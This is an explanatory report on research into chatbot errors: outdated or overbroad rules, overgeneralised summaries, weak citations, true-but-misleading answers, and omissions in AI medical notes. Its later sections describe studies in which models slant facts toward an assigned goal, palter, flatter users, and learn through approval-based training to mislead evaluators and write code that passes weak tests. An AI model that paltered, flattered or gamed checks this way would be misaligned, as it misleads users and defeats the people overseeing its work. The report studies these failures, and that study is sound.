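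Laws that change only slightly are especially easy to get wrong. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election to confirm a signature that officials could not match, but for 2026 it allows five calendar days. With Election Day on 3 November, the new period ends on Sunday the 8th instead of Tuesday the 10th. Five of the six models ISD tested gave the old rule in at least some of their answers, and a voter who relied on it could have been two days late.

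Differences between models may indicate what caused the errors. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst models was fairly small. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. The share of accurate and complete answers varied much more in Ohio, from 30% to 83% depending on the model, and in North Carolina, from 27% to 87%. If some models could find and apply the rules there, the others' failures probably had more to do with the models than with the available pages.

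A model may also make errors because it ignores a current page that conflicts with its training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with nine open models. They asked the models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. In some lists, they had swapped in wrong names, places or dates. On a 1-to-5 scale of faithfulness to the list, sentences based on altered facts scored only 0.05 lower than those based on true ones.

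In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout was given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 but wrote 1620, the real year. Restating a list is also easier than answering a question from several pages that disagree. Still, the small effect suggests that what a model learned in training seldom overrides a clear statement in the text it is given. A more likely cause of most outdated answers is that the model didn't search or found an old page. In the ISD study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and the researchers think the models probably hadn't searched.

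### Rules stated too broadly

"Prescriptions are free in the UK" is true for someone in Cardiff but false for most people in the UK. Full Fact found this kind of error when it tested several leading chatbots in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked them 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

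Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But where rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models answered as if one nation's rules applied everywhere. They also sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Under Full Fact's criteria, an answer can fail because it is false, is out of date, hides its uncertainty or changes from one day to the next.

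These errors come partly from the pages that models learn from and look up. People who write about a rule often leave out where it applies because their readers already know. Most people in the UK live in England, so pages about "UK" rules are likely to describe England's. If the question doesn't mention a place either, a model that predicts a typical answer will tend to give the most common version of the rule.

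A model may also leave out an exception that it can state when asked directly. Utah asks people voting by post to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope. If they forget, officials can check the signature instead and still count the ballot. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by post to which the rule was relevant. Only 9 of the 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

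This makes a model's knowledge hard to judge from any one question. A tester who asked only about the number would conclude that models know the rule well, but a voter who asked how to vote by post would probably never hear of it. Voters usually ask the broad question because they don't know the exception exists.

Omissions also explain most of the gap between languages. Only 55% of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Incomplete or vague answers accounted for about 64% of the difference. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length doesn't explain the omissions. When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by post in a particular state, the models gave a complete answer only 42% of the time.

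Under ISD's standard, an answer has to be complete for what the person asked and can direct them to the official office for anything further. This is more practical than listing every exception, which would make the answer too long to use. A chatbot could tell the woman in Cardiff, "No, if your doctor and pharmacy are both in Wales", and link to the rules for everyone else. That is a few words longer than "No", and it would have warned her that the rules might differ in Bristol.

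### Findings stretched beyond their study

Summaries of research can become too general in a similar way. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised this finding as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the doses, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety not in the original conclusion.

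Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- a statement about particular people becomes a statement about a whole group ("patients in the trial" becomes "patients");
- a result in the past tense moves into the present ("did not increase" becomes "does not increase");
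- a description becomes a recommendation.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion when the researchers asked only for a summary. Twenty percent of the original abstracts contained one.

| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 34%; GPT-4 Turbo: 50% | ChatGPT-4o: 65%; ChatGPT-4.5: 41% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 51% | Llama 3.3 70B: 89% |
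| Anthropic | Claude 2: 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 31%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 40% |
| DeepSeek | not tested | DeepSeek: 46% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to be worse and that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence that newer models were worse is strongest for Meta, because they ran both of its models through the same kind of connection at the same temperature. They used most of the other new models through websites, which don't show the temperature. Claude's rate doubled between version 2 and version 3.7. The difference between 3.7 and the original abstracts fell just short of statistical significance, which is weak evidence that there was no difference.

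Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised DeepSeek's rate of broad conclusions from 46% to 87%, though it lowered Claude 3.5's from 31% to 24%. The researchers compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they haven't tested the idea. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but most people can't change this setting in an ordinary chatbot.

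Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the chatbots with experts who write summaries of medical articles for other doctors. They say that the chatbots' summaries were nearly five times as likely to contain broad conclusions, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained one, the same ratio would mean that about 68% of the chatbots' did, a little more than twice the share.

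These figures count any wording broader than the original, whether or not the broader claim is true. "Coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats" may well be correct, even though the study only measured what happened to its participants. The change of tense alone will rarely mislead anyone. The change in the dulaglutide summary is more serious because a doctor could take it as advice about patients who were never in the trial.

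Models may overgeneralise partly because of how they interpret general statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models read statements such as "parental warmth is protective" more broadly than the scientists who write them may intend. Training may also contribute, since people who grade answers may prefer a confident, broad conclusion to a hedged one. Models also learn from researchers who overgeneralise. Of the 200 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 54% already contained a broad conclusion.

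*Faithful by Design* (2026) rated summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness. All three models did worst on unsupported claims, which are statements with no basis in the trial record. Selective reporting that made results look better than they were was a smaller problem. The three models had broadly similar patterns of scores, so Claude's lead in the earlier study may not extend to other kinds of error.

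### Facts that belong apart

A model can also combine two correct facts into a false one. "Wales and Scotland abolished prescription charges in 2007" is right about Wales, but Scotland didn't abolish them until 2011. When a chatbot answers from several passages, the words around each date usually make the right date the most probable. But if two passages describe similar events, the wrong date can be almost as probable.

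Chatbots are especially prone to errors on news stories that change over several days. In the EBU study, 47% of their answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant issues, not counting problems with sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates. A death toll from the first day and a description of the damage from a week later can each be accurate but give a false picture when combined.

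AI answers can also put events in the wrong order or attribute a quote to the wrong person. In a ChatGPT answer reviewed by the BBC, police reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan on appeal. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police because it implied that they had waited for the verdict. Another ChatGPT answer correctly quoted a description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair", but attributed it to President Zelensky instead of a Ukrainian minister.

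Such mix-ups are rare when the task is simple. In the sentence-writing test by Kochelka and colleagues, the largest models linked correct names with the wrong relation in about 1% of their outputs, and the smallest models did so in about 5%. Accuracy generally fell as the list of facts grew longer. The longest list had nine facts, far fewer than a typical set of news articles contains, so the rate may be higher in ordinary use.

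### Links that do not support the answer

Links are supposed to let readers check an answer. In the EBU study, a significant sourcing problem could mean that the linked page did not support the claim, that the answer had no links or that it credited an outlet without linking to it. Yle's reviewers described some links as "ceremonial citations", which looked like research but did not support the text. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about mumps.

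Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Leaving Gemini out would lower the overall figure from 31% to about 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to CBC News" without a link that supported them. The journalists had started each question by telling the chatbot to use their own outlet's reporting where possible, and EBU suspects that this prompted the phrases. Most people don't give chatbots that instruction, so the 72% may be too high for ordinary use.

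A correct answer can also come with links that don't support it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the Times. In October, when Google's AI Overviews relied on Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. It repeated the test in February 2026 with Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

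Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Readers therefore get more correct answers but can confirm fewer of them from the sources. A better model may know more from training and so give more correct answers that its search results don't confirm. That would explain why accuracy and support moved in opposite directions, though Oumi's test doesn't establish it.

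Sometimes the sources are inconsistent. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was vague and a Wikipedia article gave both years. In other cases the linked page was correct but the answer contradicted it. One summary said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's own list of members, which included him.

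Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Mistakes in the answer key would probably have affected both rounds about equally, so they don't easily explain the change between them. The objection about searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes errors more common than in everyday searches. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. The test didn't compare the summaries with what people would have learned from ordinary search results.

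Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is weaker than its test results, because it applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year. The estimate would be right only if every search produced an AI summary and people's questions were as hard as SimpleQA's.

### Whether newer models do better

Two of the studies tested the same products at different times. The EBU report compares 362 answers that the BBC collected in December 2024 with 237 from May and June 2025, and Oumi ran its two rounds four months apart.

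| Measure | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| BBC: answers with any significant issue | 51% | 37% |
| BBC: answers with a significant accuracy issue | 31% | 25% |
| Oumi: wrong answers | 15% | 9% |
| Oumi: correct answers that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

The fall from 51% to 37% in the BBC's answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be. The smaller fall came mainly from Gemini, which improved from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The BBC also changed some of its questions and switched from paid to free versions of some chatbots, which could have made the later results look worse.

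Chatbots have become less likely to refuse questions, as NewsGuard's audits also found. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the whole of the later study, so some of the newer errors may be answers to questions that chatbots would previously have refused.

The States United Democracy Center found improvement across nearly 1,000 election answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026, but fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots and search summaries. The study found that in October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. ISD's figure for June was 12%, but the two studies used different questions and systems,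 so they don't show a trend. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings that NPR reported.

Results differed greatly between chatbots in both studies. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ISD's English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In the October study, Claude and Copilot together made three-quarters of the clear errors. Most people use only one or two chatbots, so an average across all of them reflects few people's experience.

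None of these results covers the strongest models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation studies generalise from the models tested to AI as a whole, despite this kind of limit. "Chatbots overgeneralise research" would be an example if it rested only on models from 2025.

The evidence for progress is strongest for short factual questions, where newer models know more and search more reliably. It is weaker for stating the scope of a rule or finding correctly, and in Oumi's test the links got worse. Repeating the same questions would help separate real progress from chance, because a model can answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year. If it reuses some of its 22 questions, it can check whether chatbots have stopped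 presenting one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK.

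## True statements that leave a false impression

A 45-year-old in Leeds with no exemption asks a chatbot whether they will have to pay for a prescription. It replies, "Most prescription items in England are free of charge." The statement is true, so claim-by-claim scoring would give the reply 100%, but this person would owe £9.90 per item and could easily come away expecting to pay nothing.

The reply misleads partly because it counts items instead of people. Suppose four people over 60 each collect 20 free items a year, and six younger people each pay for two. Then 80 of the 92 items, or 87%, are free, even though six of the ten people pay for every item they collect.

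### What readers infer beyond the words

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how such inferences work. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the driver assumes that the passer-by is trying to help and concludes that it probably is, since a closed garage would be no use. Grice called such implied content an implicature. It depends on what people expect of a cooperative speaker: enough information, no claims without evidence, nothing irrelevant and no needless obscurity.

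The reader in Leeds asked about their own prescription. A sentence about most items helps them only if theirs is likely to be free, so they infer that it is. Grice was describing human speakers, who have intentions, and a chatbot may have none. The reader still draws the inference because they have the same expectations of any fluent reply.

Paltering means using true statements to deceive people. For example, a tenant asks whether a flat is damp, and the landlord, who has just painted over the mould, replies, "We redecorated every room in the spring." Todd Rogers and colleagues, in *Artful paltering* (2017), distinguished this from lying by omission, which is only withholding a fact. They found that people who palter focus on whether their words were true, while the people they mislead focus on the false impression. The people misled also thought worse of paltering when it answered a direct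 question, and most people use chatbots by asking direct questions.

### Ways to mislead with true statements

The simplest way to mislead with a true statement is to leave out a condition or a risk. "You can return it within 14 days" misleads a customer who has opened the box if opening it ends the right to return it. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes this problem in models' answers about privacy policies. An answer may leave out how long a company keeps personal data, or when it shares that data, and still look complete because everything in it is relevant to the question.

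An answer can also mislead by including only the facts that favour one side. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that praised an investment fund's strong past returns and left out its high risks.

Statistics can mislead in a similar way. Suppose 2 in 10,000 people get a disease each year, and a treatment lowers this to 1 in 10,000. The relative reduction is the fall divided by the original risk, (2 − 1)/2 = 50%, so it is true that the treatment "halves the risk". The absolute reduction is the fall itself, 1 in 10,000, which means that doctors would have to treat 10,000 people for a year to prevent one case. "Halves the risk" describes every row of this table equally well:

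| Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | People treated to prevent one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 |
| 200 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 percentage point | 100 |
| 2,000 in 10,000 | 1,000 in 10,000 | 50% | 10 percentage points | 10 |

An answer misleads even more if it gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. Suppose the treatment in the first row causes a serious reaction in 5 in 10,000 people. The answer "It halves the risk, and only 0.05% of people have a serious reaction" is accurate, but the treatment harms five people for each one it protects.

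True statements can also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. "Many experts recommend it" is true if 200 experts out of 10,000 do. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this a "consensus illusion": the output reflects a narrow range of views and leaves out considerable disagreement. They class it as a type of hallucination, which broadens a term that is already used loosely. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes many similar omissions. It used a language model to sort omissions in news stories into eight types, including missing comparisons, played-down risks and excluded viewpoints.

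### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Some of the best evidence on the harm that accurate but misleading content can do concerns news stories written by people, not AI. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who published it in *Science* in 2024, reasoned that a story's total effect depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people see it.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how researchers estimated the effect of vaccine headlines on Facebook users. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured the effect on participants' intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The one quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful.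 The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, then combined the predictions with Facebook's count of how many users had viewed each link.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view than unflagged ones, but few people saw them. They received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the total, according to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. The researchers estimated that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user in the US. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

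The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. Readers would expect a headline to mention the vaccine only if the vaccine was connected to the death. The article stated that the cause was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline on Facebook probably never opened it.

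The 46-fold figure compares unflagged stories with flagged ones, not true stories with false ones, and some unflagged stories may have been false but never checked. Sites with low credibility ratings accounted for 5.1% of all views. The researchers also predicted the effects of most links instead of testing them, and they measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations. But any resulting errors would have to be enormous to close a 46-fold gap.

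Multiplying how persuasive an answer is by how many people see it would make sense for chatbots too. A slightly misleading answer to a very common question could do more total harm than an outrageous answer to a rare one.

### When a model has something to promote

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, tested whether models present true facts differently when an organisation wants something from the reader. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against, in shuffled order. Twelve models summarised every set of facts twice. The first time, the researchers asked only for a concise summary to support the decision. The second time, they gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join, but never asked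 it to deceive anyone.

The models included nearly all the unfavourable facts, 99.6% under the neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal. The order and wording changed more. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often when the models had a goal, counting ties as half. The researchers also scored each fact's wording from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (in its favour). The average score rose by 0.2, as if one fact in five had gone from neutral to favourable wording, and it rose for all 12 models.

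In the insurance example, the summary gave the most a family could pay in a year as "just $8,900" instead of "$8,900". The plan did not cover care outside the insurer's network, except in listed emergencies, and the summary described this as an "emergency safety net". It also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the facts. Real answers can therefore mix slanted truths with inventions, and a fact-checker might remove the inventions but leave the slant.

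Neither larger models nor those that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. DeepSeek v4 with reasoning had the highest average distortion score, and the two GPT-5.4 models had the lowest. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios but much more in those about media, workplaces and finance, where promotional writing is common.

A small language model did the scoring. Its ratings of wording matched the researchers' own in 79% of a sample. The researchers also showed two people 50 pairs of summaries, half with the highest distortion scores and half with the lowest. Without knowing which one had a goal, they judged which summary in each pair, if either, gave a more favourable impression than the full evidence warranted. They chose the summary with a goal in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. So the scores track what readers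 find misleading, but even at the top of the scale, people often saw nothing misleading about the summary with a goal.

The neutral summaries are also an imperfect baseline. The one in the insurance example ended by warning that costs were "unpredictable", which none of the six facts stated. Giannouris and colleagues measured each change from the model's own neutral summary, so part of the shift may have been a move away from excessive caution.

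Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in older models. When they told an AI assistant to serve both a customer and a company with conflicting interests, its answers contained more paltering, vague qualifiers, empty phrases and unsupported claims. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers with paltering rose by about ten percentage points.

### Summaries and medical notes

A summary can easily include six short facts, but a model summarizing a long interview or medical appointment has to leave most of the material out.

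Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. They used another model to classify each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in about 22% of cases. They also compared each summary's wording with the first, middle and last thirds of the original, and in about 6% of cases it was noticeably closer to the first third than to the middle. Such a summary could mislead a reader if the review opens with praise and then describes a serious fault.

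Most of the changes in tone were to or from neutral, and only 1–2% of the Amazon summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that, in a test from the same project, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. But according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the test had 70 participants, and the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing. The result shows that a reversed summary can change what people buy, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary summary.

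Omissions could be more serious in medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors checked 356 drafts of notes on their own appointments. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. An omission was anything the doctor would have included when writing the note without AI.

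The doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Of the 64 notes with omissions, 45 scored 1 or 2 and seven scored 4 or 5. One of the more serious omissions was a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Another doctor reading that note would probably assume the patient had not mentioned these things, since doctors normally record them. Inventions were rarer but more often dangerous, and nine of the 41 notes containing them scored 4 or 5.

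Other studies have also found more omissions than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study in which 25 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro left something out and two contained invented information. It also cites a 2025 study that found six omissions and one invention in 50 notes by a smaller model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI notes often left out details such as how long symptoms had lasted. "The patient has a cough" is true whether the cough began two days or two months ago, but a doctor would treat the two cases differently.

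These figures don't show that AI notes are less complete than human ones, since doctors who write notes from memory at the end of a long day will leave things out too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, versus 3.94 for the clinicians' notes, but were slightly less accurate. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it didn't omit important information. However, 18 pairs is a tiny sample, and the clinicians' summaries did at least as well in most of the 70 cases.

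Omissions are also harder to catch than inventions. A doctor can spot an invented diagnosis by reading the note, but has to remember the appointment to notice that something is missing. Half of the checks in the Davis pilot took place within about four hours of the visit, but a colleague who opens the note a year later has nothing to compare it with.

### Why models do this without any aim to deceive

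Short answers have to leave things out, and the omissions add up. Suppose a rule has ten exceptions, each affecting a different 2% of readers. Leaving out one misleads very few people, but leaving out all ten misleads 20% of readers.

A model can also pass on a slant from its sources. If the press release and the news stories about a treatment give only the relative risk, a model that summarises them accurately will do the same. JANUS doesn't test this, because it gave its models all the relevant facts.

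A model can introduce a slant when it combines sources. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. The software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews produce more of these because they resemble one another more than real ones do. "Customers praise the battery life" could then be a fair summary of the reviews but falsely imply that real buyers agree. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers had to rely on signs that a product was less likely to have fake reviews, such as Amazon selling it directly.

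The wording of a question can also make a true answer misleading. Someone who asks, "What are the benefits of this supplement?" may get an accurate list of benefits and no risks, and infer that the supplement is worth taking. Other questions lack a necessary detail, as the one from the woman in Cardiff did. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately incomplete requests, in which models assumed the missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time. The answer may then be correct only for someone in a different situation.

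### Deciding what counts as misleading

Every summary omits something. A full reply to the reader in Leeds would list all the exemptions, explain prepayment certificates and describe the rules in Scotland. If any omission made an answer misleading, every answer would be misleading and the term would be useless, so testers need a standard for which omissions count.

One way to judge whether a true statement misleads is to compare it with its source. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares previews of news stories with the full articles to find omissions that change how a reader would interpret the story. This works well for the headline about the doctor's death because the article contained the missing caveat. But it can't detect a slant in the article, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot that answers from memory.

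Another method is expert judgment, as in the Davis pilot. Doctors know which details matter, but they don't always agree, and each note had only one judge. A fixed checklist is more consistent. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, trained raters scored ten elements of each note as unacceptable, partially acceptable or fully acceptable, without knowing who or what had written it. But a checklist can't cover every unusual detail that matters for a particular patient.

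Testers can also judge the overall impression a text gives, as *AuditFraudBench* (2026) does with companies' reports to investors. It counts a passage as misleading if the passage creates a distorted impression, even if no statement in it is false on its own. For example, a company might credit its growth to customer demand when the growth depended on pushing excess stock onto distributors. The people labelling these passages had evidence from enforcement cases about what each company had done, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer seldom knows as much about the facts behind it.

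Some answers are clearly misleading, but people disagree about many others. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering and other misleading language, agreement among the participants ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's AI grader matched the participants' judgment in every case where at least 80% of them agreed.

A more practical standard is whether the omission would change what the reader does. Liang and colleagues applied a version of this in a simulated shop, where they measured how good people's choices were after talking to an AI assistant. Before the assistant had any extra training to please users, paltering (misleading people with true statements) lowered the value of those choices about as much as unsupported claims did. This standard lets testers ignore harmless omissions, but it misses false beliefs that people don't act on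 straight away.

If misinformation is content that leaves a reasonable reader believing something false, testers could check for it more directly. They could show the short answer to one group and a full explanation to another, then ask both groups a factual question, such as "How much will you pay for one item?" If far more people in the first group get it wrong, the short answer is misleading, and nobody has to decide what "misleading" means. The groups would have to resemble the people who ask such questions, since a pensioner who read that most items are free would correctly expect to pay nothing.

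Testers would still have to choose how many wrong beliefs to tolerate. A stricter limit makes sense when the error could do serious harm or when a few words would prevent it. For example, "halves the risk, from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000" is only slightly longer than "halves the risk". For the reader in Leeds, "Yes, £9.90 per item unless you're exempt" is even shorter than the reply about most items being free.

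## How training on human approval favours convincing answers

Someone in Leeds asks a chatbot, "I'm 58, so my prescriptions are free now, aren't they?" They aren't, because the age exemption in England starts at 60 and this person has no other exemption. The chatbot might still reply, "Yes, that's right! At 58 you no longer have to pay." The reply is friendly and clear, and the person would probably prefer it to a correction, at least until they found out at the pharmacy that they had to pay. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people often choose before they know which answer is right.

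### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a form of post-training that starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score, r, called its reward. The gap between two rewards determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other:

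P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%. Once the reward model fits the raters' choices, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. People don't read most of these answers.

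Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one. They spot the error 30% of the time, and when they do, they choose the wrong answer in only 5% of cases. The other 70% of the time, they miss the error and choose the wrong answer in 80% of cases. The wrong answer therefore wins 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 80% = 57.5% of comparisons. To predict that figure, the reward model has to score the wrong answer about 0.3 higher than the right one, because ln(0.575/0.425) ≈ 0.3.

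The raters in this example don't prefer falsehoods, and those who notice the error nearly always reject it. The result depends on how often they notice:

| How often raters spot the error | Wrong answer wins | Its reward compared with the right answer's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.5% | 0.97 higher |
| 30% | 57.5% | 0.30 higher |
| 40% | 50% | Equal |
| 60% | 35% | 0.62 lower |
| 90% | 12.5% | 1.95 lower |

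Training can turn an answer's small advantage into a large one. Developers usually limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the standard method in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

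If the two answers start out equally likely, the wrong one's share rises to 57.5% when β is 1, 82% when β is 5 and 95% when β is 10. The share rises much less if the wrong answer was very unlikely to begin with. When β is 5, it rises from 1% to only about 4%.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now well out of date. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after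 RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages; votes from a public site that compares chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests per problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

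The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier.

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often cited irrelevant evidence, or started by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence, which included statistics, was more believable. The model's programs became harder to read but better at passing the few tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

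The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because the reward came from simple tests that imitated the evaluators' habits. But those tests had the same weakness as human approval, since they missed many errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The training method was otherwise similar, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

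### Claims that stop following the facts

"Machine Bullshit", by Liang and colleagues, shows how training for satisfaction can weaken the connection between what a model claims and the information it has. In a simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature. The assistant was given information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. The researchers ran 1,200 scenarios of each kind with a small Llama model, before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

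| Feature in the assistant's information | Assistant claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Assistant claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Before the training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature, but only 39% afterwards. Satisfaction still rose, and more than 80% of responses now got the top rating.

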